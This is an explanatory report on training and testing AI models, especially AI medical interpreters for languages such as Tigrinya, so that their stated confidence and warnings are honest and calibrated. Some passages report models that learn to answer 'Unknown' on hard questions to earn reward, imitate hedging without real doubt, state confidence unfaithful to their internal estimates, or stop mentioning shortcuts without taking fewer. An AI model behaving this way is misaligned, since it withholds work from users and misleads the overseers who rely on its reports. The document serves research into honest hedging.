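Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested a public reward model in *Relying on the Unreliable*. It gave plain answers an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" 0.82, and hedged ones −1.86. In the human choices behind such scores, emphasis was slightly more common in the replies people rejected, but people also chose hedged replies 9% less often than plain ones. The training therefore favoured plain statements, which include renderings without a warning. The models and ratings date from 2023 or earlier, and developers have since written rules calling for more candour.

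Rewarding a model only for right answers makes it more confident. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on maths problems this way, and its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its accuracy also improved, but its calibration error, counting only answers on which it was too confident, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The reward is the same for a lucky guess as for a well-founded answer, so the training doesn't teach the model to tell them apart.

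### The Brier score

To reward honesty about doubt, a developer needs a proper scoring rule. This is a formula under which a forecaster does best, on average, by stating the true probability. The best known is the Brier score, which treats the squared error as a penalty:

penalty = (c − a)²

Here c is the stated confidence, and a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time. If it states 0.6, its expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If it claims certainty, it pays nothing when right and 1 when wrong, so it expects 0.40. For any true probability p, the expected penalty is

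p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The model can reduce the first part only by giving better answers. The second part penalizes it for misstating its confidence, and is zero only when c equals p.

Squaring the error is essential. If the penalty were the absolute difference between c and a, the same model's expected penalty would be 0.48 for stating 0.6 and only 0.40 for claiming certainty, so it would learn to overstate its confidence.

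### Adding a calibration reward

A model that cared only about the Brier penalty could give a deliberately wrong answer, state a confidence of zero and pay nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevent this by adding a point for a right answer:

reward = a − (c − a)²

| | States 0.9 | States 0.6 | States 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | −0.81 | −0.36 | 0 |

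If a model is right with probability p and states p as its confidence, its average reward is p². The reward rises from 0.36 at 60% accuracy to 0.64 at 80%, so the model gains by finding better answers, and a deliberate mistake earns nothing.

This doesn't work with every proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score, another common one, has no limit on its penalties. Under it, an honest model that is right 60% of the time would expect a total reward of −0.07, but it could get 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting zero confidence in it.

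Damani and colleagues used the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the more successful attempts more likely. In their main experiment, it went as follows:

1. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, received a question with eight paragraphs of text. The researchers had removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of the questions, and both from another third.
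2. It wrote 32 responses. Each contained its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence between 0 and 1.
3. A program compared each answer with the known one and calculated the reward.
4. Training made the responses with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable.
5. The process continued through 20,000 questions.

They then tested the model on similar questions and on six unfamiliar sets, including maths and science. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

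| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | ECE, similar questions | Accuracy, unfamiliar sets | ECE, unfamiliar sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this kind | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Calibration reward, tested without the written analysis | 61.7% | 0.09 | 56.5% | 0.26 |

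The model became well calibrated on familiar material with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar material its confidence was still off by 21 points on average, though the ordinary reward had made calibration worse than it was before training. A company that trained an interpreter on news articles and sold it to clinics should expect a similar drop in calibration.

The written analysis more than doubled the length of the responses, which would delay a live conversation. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than the analysis. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained only for right answers to analyse its doubts, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

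### Separating the answer from the confidence

Ma and colleagues found that this method could reduce accuracy. On five sets of maths problems, a model trained with Damani and colleagues' reward got 56.5% right, with an ECE of 0.139. A model trained with Ma and colleagues' own method, DCPO, got 60.8% right, with an ECE of 0.128.

DCPO rewards the answer and the confidence separately, so training adjusts the words of the answer only according to whether it was right, and the confidence number only according to its calibration. The confidence target for each attempt is also less erratic, because it combines whether that attempt was right with the model's success rate across eight attempts at the same problem, which is 0.625 if five succeed.

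Damani and colleagues prove that the behaviour that receives the highest reward under their method is both accurate and honest, but their proof doesn't show that training will reach it. Ma and colleagues show that while a model is still overconfident, the changes that would improve its accuracy conflict with those that would improve its calibration, so training may never reach the best behaviour.

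Part of the accuracy gap may come from requiring the model to state its confidence. A model trained only for right answers scored 60.4% without that requirement and 57.4% with it. Damani and colleagues' method scored only about one point below the 57.4%.

DCPO also has weaknesses. It penalises the plain distance from the target, which isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time but can't tell which answers are right, and its target is the average of its success rate and the individual result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The target is then 0.8 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones, and the model minimises its average distance by always stating 0.8. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) adds that both rewards still change the same parameters, so the separation is incomplete.

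Newer work continues to adjust the method. *RL-ARC* (2026), for example, also uses the confidence a model states while it is still reasoning. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that in such training, a model learns only from confidence values it already produces. A model that nearly always states 0.9 or 0.95 will rarely learn that 0.6 would have earned a higher reward.

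### When giving up pays

A badly balanced reward can teach a model to hedge on everything difficult. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model with various rewards. With the Brier penalty alone, the model got almost everything wrong, including easy maths problems that it solved 95% of the time after ordinary training.

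Doubling the Brier penalty in Damani and colleagues' formula caused subtler damage. If a model has probability p of being right and reports it honestly, its expected reward becomes p(2p − 1). This is negative when p is below 50%, so the model gets a higher reward by answering "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. On questions with missing paragraphs, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on the easiest third and from 21% to 10% on the hardest. With the penalty at its original weight, accuracy hardly changed.

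An interpreter trained with the doubled penalty might refuse difficult sentences or keep asking for repetition. It would do this most often in languages it translates badly, where patients are least likely to have another interpreter. To prevent this, developers should reduce the reward for each refusal or question, roughly in proportion to the harm the interruption does.

Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that punish overconfidence more than excessive caution, without rewarding deliberate errors. These might suit interpreting, where a missed warning usually does more harm than an unnecessary one. The rewards generally preserved accuracy, though the most cautious version reduced it from 53% to 33% on the easiest questions in one set of maths problems.

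### Adapting the reward to translation

All these rewards treat an answer as right or wrong, but a translation can be perfect, slightly stiff or dangerously wrong. Tan and colleagues leave partial credit to future work.

If a developer replaced *a* in the formula with a quality score between 0 and 1, the stated confidence would predict average quality. A confidence of 0.9 could then mean that the rendering is certainly a little clumsy, or that it has a one in ten chance of naming the wrong drug.

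The changed formula would also favour vague renderings. Suppose one rendering has a 60% chance of being perfect and a 40% chance of being worthless. If the model reports its confidence honestly, the expected reward is 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36. A vaguer rendering that is certain to score 0.55 would get a reward of 0.55, even though its average quality is lower. A model trained this way might learn to translate every description of chest pain as "discomfort".

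It seems better to keep the confidence number tied to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the rendering contains a critical error, and to reward translation quality separately. DCPO's division would fit this well, because training would adjust the translated words for quality and the confidence number for calibration. The number would stay out of the speaker's testimony.

Getting the renderings judged is the harder problem. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, a program could match each of the 640,000 answers, 32 for each of 20,000 questions, against a known one. No developer is likely to pay Tigrinya speakers to mark that many renderings, so a quality-estimation program would have to judge most of them.

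The model would then learn to predict whether the program will pass a translation. Suppose 80 of 100 translations have no critical error, and the program passes all 80 but also 10 of the 20 faulty ones. The model would get the highest reward by stating an average confidence of 0.9, and it would look perfectly calibrated in any test that used the same program. If the program can't check a medical term, training won't teach the model to lower its confidence in its translation of that term.

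Alternatively, the developer could train the model's confidence on a few thousand renderings that people had marked in advance. Ma and colleagues tried something similar in maths, using responses that the current version of the model hadn't produced. Accuracy fell from 60.8% to 56.3%, and expected calibration error rose from 0.128 to 0.223. Human marks might therefore be more useful for identifying which errors the judging program misses, and for correcting the model's confidence after training with a method such as temperature scaling.

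### Does hedging learned in English transfer?

If a model that learned to hedge in English also hedged well in Tigrinya, a developer could avoid most of this work. There appears to be no published test of this for translation, or of whether a model trained with a calibration reward in English is also well calibrated in a low-resource language. The closest evidence is about maths.

Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *More Capable, Less Faithful*, gave models problems in English, French and Greek. The problems came from an existing English set, which Claude Sonnet 5 translated. Many are unsolvable because essential information is missing or contradictory. The researchers then trained a simple program to predict from a model's inner layers whether a problem was solvable. A single program trained on all the languages did at least as well as separate ones, which suggests that models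 represent solvability in much the same way in each language. But the signal was weaker in Greek than in English.

The models' written answers often didn't match the predictions from their inner layers. With an ordinary prompt, the verdicts of Google's Gemma 4 on unsolvable problems agreed with those predictions only 27% of the time in English and 29% in Greek. When the prompt allowed it to declare a problem unsolvable, agreement rose to 76% and 79%. This is another reason to give an AI interpreter a separate field for reporting doubt.

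These results suggest that some of what a model learns about its own errors in English could carry over to other languages. Kyriakou and colleagues similarly found that a predictor trained on French also worked in Spanish and Polish. But far more text exists in Greek than in Tigrinya, and a model that notices when a maths problem lacks a number may not notice when it has misunderstood an idiom.

Work on less common languages has used other methods. *CausalAbstain* (2025) compares ways of getting models to abstain from answering in languages including Bengali, Telugu, Nepali and Kannada. These methods need two to ten model requests per question, which would be slow in conversation.

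Even if the signal transfers, a developer would still need marked Tigrinya examples to set the threshold.

### Hedging by language instead of by sentence

Zoumpoulidi and colleagues also tested two versions of Meta's Llama that other developers had adapted to French and Greek. When the prompt allowed abstaining, each version recognised more unsolvable problems in its adapted language than in English, but also wrongly gave up on more of the solvable ones. The extra training seems to have made the models more likely to abstain in that language, but not much better at deciding when to.

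A calibration reward can encourage the same shortcut. Suppose an interpreter handles equal numbers of Spanish and Tigrinya sentences, and gets 98% of the Spanish and 70% of the Tigrinya right. Within Tigrinya, it gets 80% of the easier half right and 60% of the harder half.

| What the model states for Tigrinya | Expected Brier penalty in Tigrinya |
|---|---|
| 0.84, its average over both languages | 0.23 |
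| 0.70, its average in Tigrinya | 0.21 |
| 0.80 or 0.60, depending on the sentence | 0.20 |

A model can get most of the improvement just by recognising that a sentence is in Tigrinya, which is trivial. Recognising which sentences are hard takes real knowledge of the language and adds only half as much again. The model may therefore report 0.70 confidence for every Tigrinya sentence, which is well calibrated but useless for warning users about particular sentences.

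OpenAI notes that a small model with no ability in Māori can simply answer "I don't know", while a model with some ability has to estimate how confident to be. An AI interpreter usually has some ability in the low-resource language it is interpreting, so it has to make this estimate.

DCPO's target might help, because it depends on how often the model succeeds at each sentence. A developer could also include both easy and hard training sentences in every language, and reward the model for ranking them correctly within that language.

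### Learning the words without the estimate

A developer could fine-tune a model, without using rewards, on transcripts of human interpreters asking for clarification. The model would learn when people tend to ask, for example after a loud noise or an unusual drug name, but not necessarily when its own translation is likely to be wrong. A human interpreter may need to ask about a drug name that the model translates reliably, and may easily understand a village idiom that wasn't in the model's training data.

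Terranova and colleagues conclude that training models to follow instructions may improve how they express confidence while distorting their internal calibration. Marashian and colleagues found little to no correlation between the confidence two older models stated about words in a translation and the confidence implied by the models' probabilities. Even so, for one of the models, the best measure of stated confidence found wrong words with an average F1 of 0.17, compared with 0.13 for the best measure based on probabilities and 0.06 for random guessing.

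The safest design may be to train the model only to estimate its confidence and leave the wording to ordinary software. When confidence fell below a threshold, the software would play a recorded warning. The warning would then always depend on the estimate, and the developer could improve the estimate without changing the words patients hear.

Penalties in training can also change what a model writes more than what it does. In October 2026, Google described a model that was penalised for taking shortcuts and then discussed them less often, but did not necessarily take fewer. Similarly, a company that penalised its interpreter for warnings that users found annoying might get fewer warnings but just as many errors.

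## Testing whether hedges are honest

After training a model to hedge, a developer must test whether its hedges are honest. An honest hedge is *faithful*, which means the doubt a system expresses matches its own best estimate of how likely it is to be right. That estimate must also be *calibrated*, so that it matches how often the system is right.

A system can meet either condition without the other. Suppose four AI interpreters each render 100 sentences about doses into Tigrinya, and each gets 90% of the easy half right and 50% of the hard half. (The numbers are invented.)

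| Interpreter | Internal estimate, easy and hard sentences | Stated confidence, easy and hard sentences | Faithful? | Estimate calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% and 95% | 95% and 95% | Yes | No |
| B | 90% and 50% | 95% and 95% | No | Yes |
| C | 90% and 50% | 70% and 70% | No | Yes |
| D | 90% and 50% | 90% and 50% | Yes | Yes |

Interpreter A needs more Tigrinya data, or at least a correction such as temperature scaling. Interpreter B already computes a good estimate, so its developer only has to change what it displays. Interpreter C is right 70% of the time overall, so it would pass a test that compared stated confidence with accuracy, but a doctor couldn't tell which sentences to ask about again.

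In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue that developers can make a model faithful even if they can't make it good at detecting its own errors, because faithfulness depends only on the model's internal state and its output. They call a faithful model's confident errors "honest mistakes".

Such mistakes can still be dangerous. Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, found that Gemini, translating from Nigerian Fulfulde, several times produced "frog" where the speaker meant "fever". If Gemini would produce "frog" on every attempt, leaving out a hedge is faithful, but the doctor still doesn't learn about the fever. A hospital therefore needs calibration above all, while testing faithfulness mainly helps the developer find what to repair.

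### Comparing a hedge with repeated answers

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tested the faithfulness of 16 language models on questions in English. Their method has four steps:

1. A second language model splits an answer into separate claims and rates how decisively the answer words each one, from 0 to 1.
2. The tested model answers the same question 20 more times.
3. The second model checks how many of those answers support each claim. That share is the tested model's confidence in the claim.
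4. A program averages the gaps between decisiveness and confidence, and subtracts the result from 1.

For an answer with N claims, the score is

F = 1 − (1/N) × Σ |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose an interpreter renders a dose as "fifteen milligrams" without a hedge, so its decisiveness is 1. If 12 of 20 further attempts also give fifteen and the others give fifty, its confidence is 0.6, and its score is also 0.6. A hedge with a decisiveness of 0.6 would have scored a perfect 1.

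Liu and colleagues then averaged the scores over ten levels of confidence, so that doubtful answers counted as much as confident ones. On that scale, a model that never hedges scores about 0.5. Without instructions to express doubt, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. With the best of several simple prompts, chosen for each set of questions, they averaged between 0.50 and 0.62.

However, a model that hedged every claim at a strength of 0.5 would score 0.75 on this scale, better than any of those averages, although its hedges would contain no information. A tester should therefore also check that hedges get stronger as confidence falls. In 14 of the 16 models, the rank correlation between average decisiveness and average confidence was below 0.25.

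The study also shows that bringing a model's confidence closer to its accuracy doesn't guarantee faithful hedges. Two methods designed to do this cut the faithfulness scores of four models from between 0.51 and 0.62 to between 0.10 and 0.29. All 16 models in the study, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old. Yona and colleagues cite newer work in which models that reason before answering express their confidence better.

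A tester who uses this method on translations has to decide how to count omissions. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) defines confidence as the share of repeated answers that don't contradict a claim. If half the repeated translations said "fifteen milligrams" and the other half left out the dose, none would contradict the claim, so confidence would be 100%. Liu and colleagues count an answer that doesn't address the claim as half a disagreement, which would give 75%. Counting each omission as a full disagreement would give 50%, which seems right for a dose because the patient still hasn't been told the correct amount.

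A hospital can run this test without the developer's help by playing the same recording to the product 20 times. But if the developer has turned off random variation, the product will give the same translation every time, and the hospital will learn nothing about the product's confidence.

### Comparing a hedge with internal signals

A developer can also look inside the model. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained simple programs called probes to read the inner layers of three small open models. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with how often the model answered a question correctly. But the pattern of activity that predicted accuracy was almost unrelated to the pattern that predicted the model's stated confidence, so these models resembled interpreter B.

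When a model was asked for an answer and a confidence level together, the patterns for its internal estimate and its stated confidence diverged further, pointing in nearly opposite directions. Calibration improved by a factor of four to seven when Miao and Ungar read the internal estimate and adjusted the stated confidence to match it.

Other studies of small models had similar results. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models reported nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right, while probes could partly separate right answers from wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested a model that predicts events. Forecasts it gave a 93% probability came true 70% of the time. Its stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.093, compared with 0.044 for a probe.

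Internal signals aren't always so good at predicting whether an answer is right. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found a model that declined to answer when its internal confidence was low, as a faithful system should. But a probe of the same model had an AUROC of only 0.59 for telling right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance, so the model was closer to interpreter A.

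Unlike these studies, Terranova and colleagues compared languages, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages and 23 versions of open models. Averaged over all confidence measures, calibration was best in English, although its lead over French could be due to chance. The gap between languages remained after they accounted for differences in accuracy. Having the models add a verbal hedge to their answers raised the calibration error of their internal probabilities from 0.11 to 0.28. Together with Miao and Ungar's result, this suggests that a developer should get the translation first and ask about confidence in a separate step.

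Marashian and colleagues seem to have made the only direct comparison on translation. They asked two older models for a numerical confidence in each word and compared it with the probability the model had given that word. The correlations were between 0.09 and 0.18 in the five languages they tested. Other ways of asking mostly gave lower correlations, some of them negative. But a model can split its probability between correct synonyms, so the hedges may have been more faithful than these correlations suggest. The stated confidences were also all multiples of 0.1, which is too coarse for a threshold such as 0.97.

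The wording of the prompt can also change the result. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most tests of stated confidence use a single prompt. A tester should try several, including the exact one used in the product.

Even a model that passes may have learned a shortcut. Yona and colleagues warn that models can imitate the style of hedging, for example by hedging whenever a question mentions something rare. A developer could check for this by giving an interpreter a glossary that includes the Tigrinya term for a rare drug. If its translations become consistent and correct but it still hedges, the hedge depends on the word's rarity rather than the system's uncertainty.

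### What evaluations of commercial systems measure

Ideally, a hospital would ask the company what share of critical errors its interpreter flags in Tigrinya, and how many good translations it flags by mistake. No published evaluation of a commercial AI interpreter appears to report either figure.

The published evaluations don't test whether hedges are honest. *EviSI* (2026) used professional interpreters' scores of 2,034 outputs from six commercial speech interpreters, working between English and Chinese, to test whether an automatic evaluator would rank the systems in the same order. In *Measuring AI Interpreting Accuracy*, the interpreting company Boostlingo compared its own AI with two other systems on more than 300 utterances, using three standard accuracy metrics, and reported that its own was ahead. In a separate announcement, *New Study Helps Define How AI Interpreting Should Be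 Measured*, the company admits that the industry has no widely accepted standard.

Headlines can also overstate what a study tested. Pennic (2026), in *NEJM Catalyst Study Validates No Barrier's Hybrid AI-Human Model*, says an independent study at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, validated No Barrier's product for "high-stakes surgical communication". According to Specialist Language Courses, the study asked 23 Spanish-speaking surgical patients whether they preferred the AI or a human interpreter in simulated consultations. Patients' preferences are weak evidence of safety, and Spanish is the easiest case for AI interpreting.

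Bansal and colleagues come closest to what a hospital needs, although they tested written text. Graders checked English translations of sentences about the COVID-19 pandemic and counted an error as critical if it could mislead readers or affect their health, safety, money or legal position. The table shows the share of sentences with a critical error, and the ranges show differences between graders. Lingala is spoken in the two Congos and Dinka in South Sudan.

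| Translation into English from | Microsoft Translator | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0–2.4% | 0–2.4% |
| Lingala | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| Tigrinya (Eritrean) | 11.3% | 6.6% |
| Dinka | Not supported | 38.1–59.5% |

These rates are for translation into English, which is the easier direction. None of the systems in the study produced usable translations from English into Tigrinya, according to automatic scores. The study didn't test whether the systems could identify their own errors.

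### Recordings and annotators for one language

A hospital or court that wants to know whether an interpreter's warnings work in Tigrinya will therefore have to test them itself or share the testing with others.

A test should start with recordings of native speakers, since machine-translated test sentences make systems look better than they are. Patients should speak in their own words, with pauses and unfinished sentences, and doctors should speak as they do at work. Because real asylum claims are confidential, a court could ask volunteers to tell invented stories of fleeing and being arrested. The recordings should include plenty of doses, dates, negatives and family terms. Fifty speakers with 20 utterances each would be better than five with 200, because with only five speakers, one unusual voice could produce most of the errors.

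Existing collections of translated sentences aren't a safe substitute, even when people translated them. *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025) had speakers of four languages recheck FLORES+, a standard benchmark. They found 13 critical errors in Jinghpaw (a language of northern Myanmar), four in Japanese and one in South Azerbaijani.

Two professional interpreters, working separately, should then compare each recording with its rendering without seeing whether the system gave a warning. Professionals seem to be stricter than lay readers about serious errors. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation*, some lay participants accepted small grammatical faults, while medical interpreters had little tolerance for distorted meaning or wrong terminology.

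A clinician, or an asylum lawyer if a court is running the test, should grade the consequences of each difference the interpreters find. In Feinberg and colleagues' study, a clinician judged that using "fissure" for "laceration" wasn't clinically significant, but using "cyst" for "sciatica" was.

Testers can supplement these grades by checking what listeners understand. Attanasio and colleagues used questions about critical details such as names, doses and allergies. Testers could ask Tigrinya speakers similar questions after they hear only the translation. A proposal described in Slator's *Why Medical AI Translation Validation Should be Different* would require patients to understand an AI translation at least as well as a professional one.

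### How many renderings to test

Suppose the test covers 1,000 renderings, 2% of which contain a critical error. The system flags 80% of the critical errors and 10% of the other renderings.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical error | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No critical error | 98 | 882 | 980 |

The 10% false-alarm rate is fairly precise, with a margin of about two percentage points either way. The 80% detection rate rests on only 20 errors and is much less certain. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that are reasonably consistent with a measured rate p in n cases:

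(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. If the system flagged 16 of 20 critical errors, p is 0.8, n is 20, and the range is 58% to 92%. The system might miss anywhere from one critical error in twelve to two in five. Even if it had flagged 18 of the 20, the range would start at 70%.

More renderings narrow the range, but slowly.

| Renderings tested | Critical errors expected at 2% | Range around a measured detection rate of 80% |
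|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 58–92% |
| 3,000 | 60 | 68–88% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 71–87% |
| 12,500 | 250 | 75–84% |

The hospital needs roughly 3,000 renderings to get a margin of error of about ten points either way. If two interpreters each spend two minutes checking every rendering, the work takes 200 hours. Few hospitals would pay for this on their own, but a national health service or a group of hospitals could do it once for each language and product.

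A test needs fewer renderings in a language where the systems make more errors. At the rates Bansal and colleagues found for written Tigrinya, 1,000 renderings would contain between 66 and 113 critical errors, enough for a margin of ten points or less. Languages like Spanish, where the systems make few errors, would therefore need the largest tests.

A hospital needs still more recordings if its patients speak different dialects. If the 20 errors were split evenly between Eritrean and Ethiopian Tigrinya, and the system flagged eight of ten in each, the range for the share of errors it catches would be 49% to 94% in each dialect. The test couldn't rule out that the warnings worked well in one dialect and badly in the other. Bansal and colleagues report that neither Google nor Microsoft specified which variety of Tigrinya its system supported, so a hospital can't assume that results for one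 apply to the other. It should collect enough recordings for each dialect its patients speak, or state which dialects it hasn't tested.

When critical errors are rare, a few annotator mistakes can greatly distort a system's measured detection rate. If annotators wrongly marked 1% of the good renderings as critical errors, they would add about ten false cases to the 20 real ones. The system would flag only about one of those ten, so its measured detection rate would fall from 80% to 57%. Two people should therefore check every rendering and discuss any disagreements.

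Testers can save effort by recording more sentences of the kinds where errors do the most harm, and reporting the results for each kind separately. Planting errors in good renderings would also take less effort than waiting for real ones, but it is a worse option because detectors catch artificial errors more easily, as the AskQE tests showed.

The hospital should also look at the detection and false-alarm rates together, at several thresholds. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its right answers.

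The most useful result for a doctor may be the risk that a rendering without a warning contains a critical error. In the example, four of 886 such renderings did (0.45%), but the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.2%. Only 14% of the renderings with a warning had a critical error, which is another reason to word warnings as requests for confirmation rather than announcements of a mistake.

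### After deployment

A test result applies to one version of a product, and an update can make the product worse. Bansal and colleagues scored Google's Somali-to-English translations by how closely they matched human translations. The scores were 57.5 in 2023, 37.1 in 2025 and 59.4 in 2026. A hospital that approved the system in 2023 could have been using a far worse version in 2025 without knowing.

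The hospital should therefore keep its test recordings and replay them after every update. Annotators then need to check only the renderings that have changed, which makes retesting much cheaper. The company shouldn't have the recordings, because it could train the product on them. Contracts should require it to announce updates and store the version number with each conversation.

Real conversations will still contain things the test didn't, such as new drugs, noisier rooms and other dialects. With patients' consent, the hospital can record a sample of appointments for interpreters to review. The sample has to include renderings without warnings, because reviewing only the flagged ones would never reveal a missed error. This is slow work, because at a missed-error rate of 0.45%, interpreters who checked 200 unflagged renderings a month would find about one critical error in that time.

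Medical notes are a poor substitute for recordings. Many doctors now use AI scribes, programs that listen to an appointment and write it up. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* found that more than half of the interpreter errors scripted into simulated appointments ended up in the notes. A reviewer who read only the notes could easily mistake such an error for something the patient had said.

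User reports are inexpensive to collect and can reveal serious failures, such as a rendering in the wrong language, but users report only what they notice. Feinberg and colleagues cite research on live machine interpreting in which health professionals thought they had achieved their goal in over 80% of consultations but were satisfied with the communication in only 54%. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that the system works. Patients should be able to report problems in their own language, and human interpreters and lawyers who later find errors should be able to report them too.

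The hospital can also count warnings each week by language, which requires no annotators. If the share of Tigrinya translations with a warning suddenly fell from 11% to 5%, the hospital would need a review to tell whether the translations had improved or the detector had stopped working.

Before launch, the hospital should decide which results would make it suspend a language. Suppose it chose to suspend Tigrinya if reviewers found four or more missed critical errors in a month's sample of 200. At the original rate of 0.45%, this would happen by chance in only about one month in 75. But if an update quadrupled the rate, the rule would still take about two months on average to trigger. Replaying the test recordings could reveal the problem before any patient used the new version.
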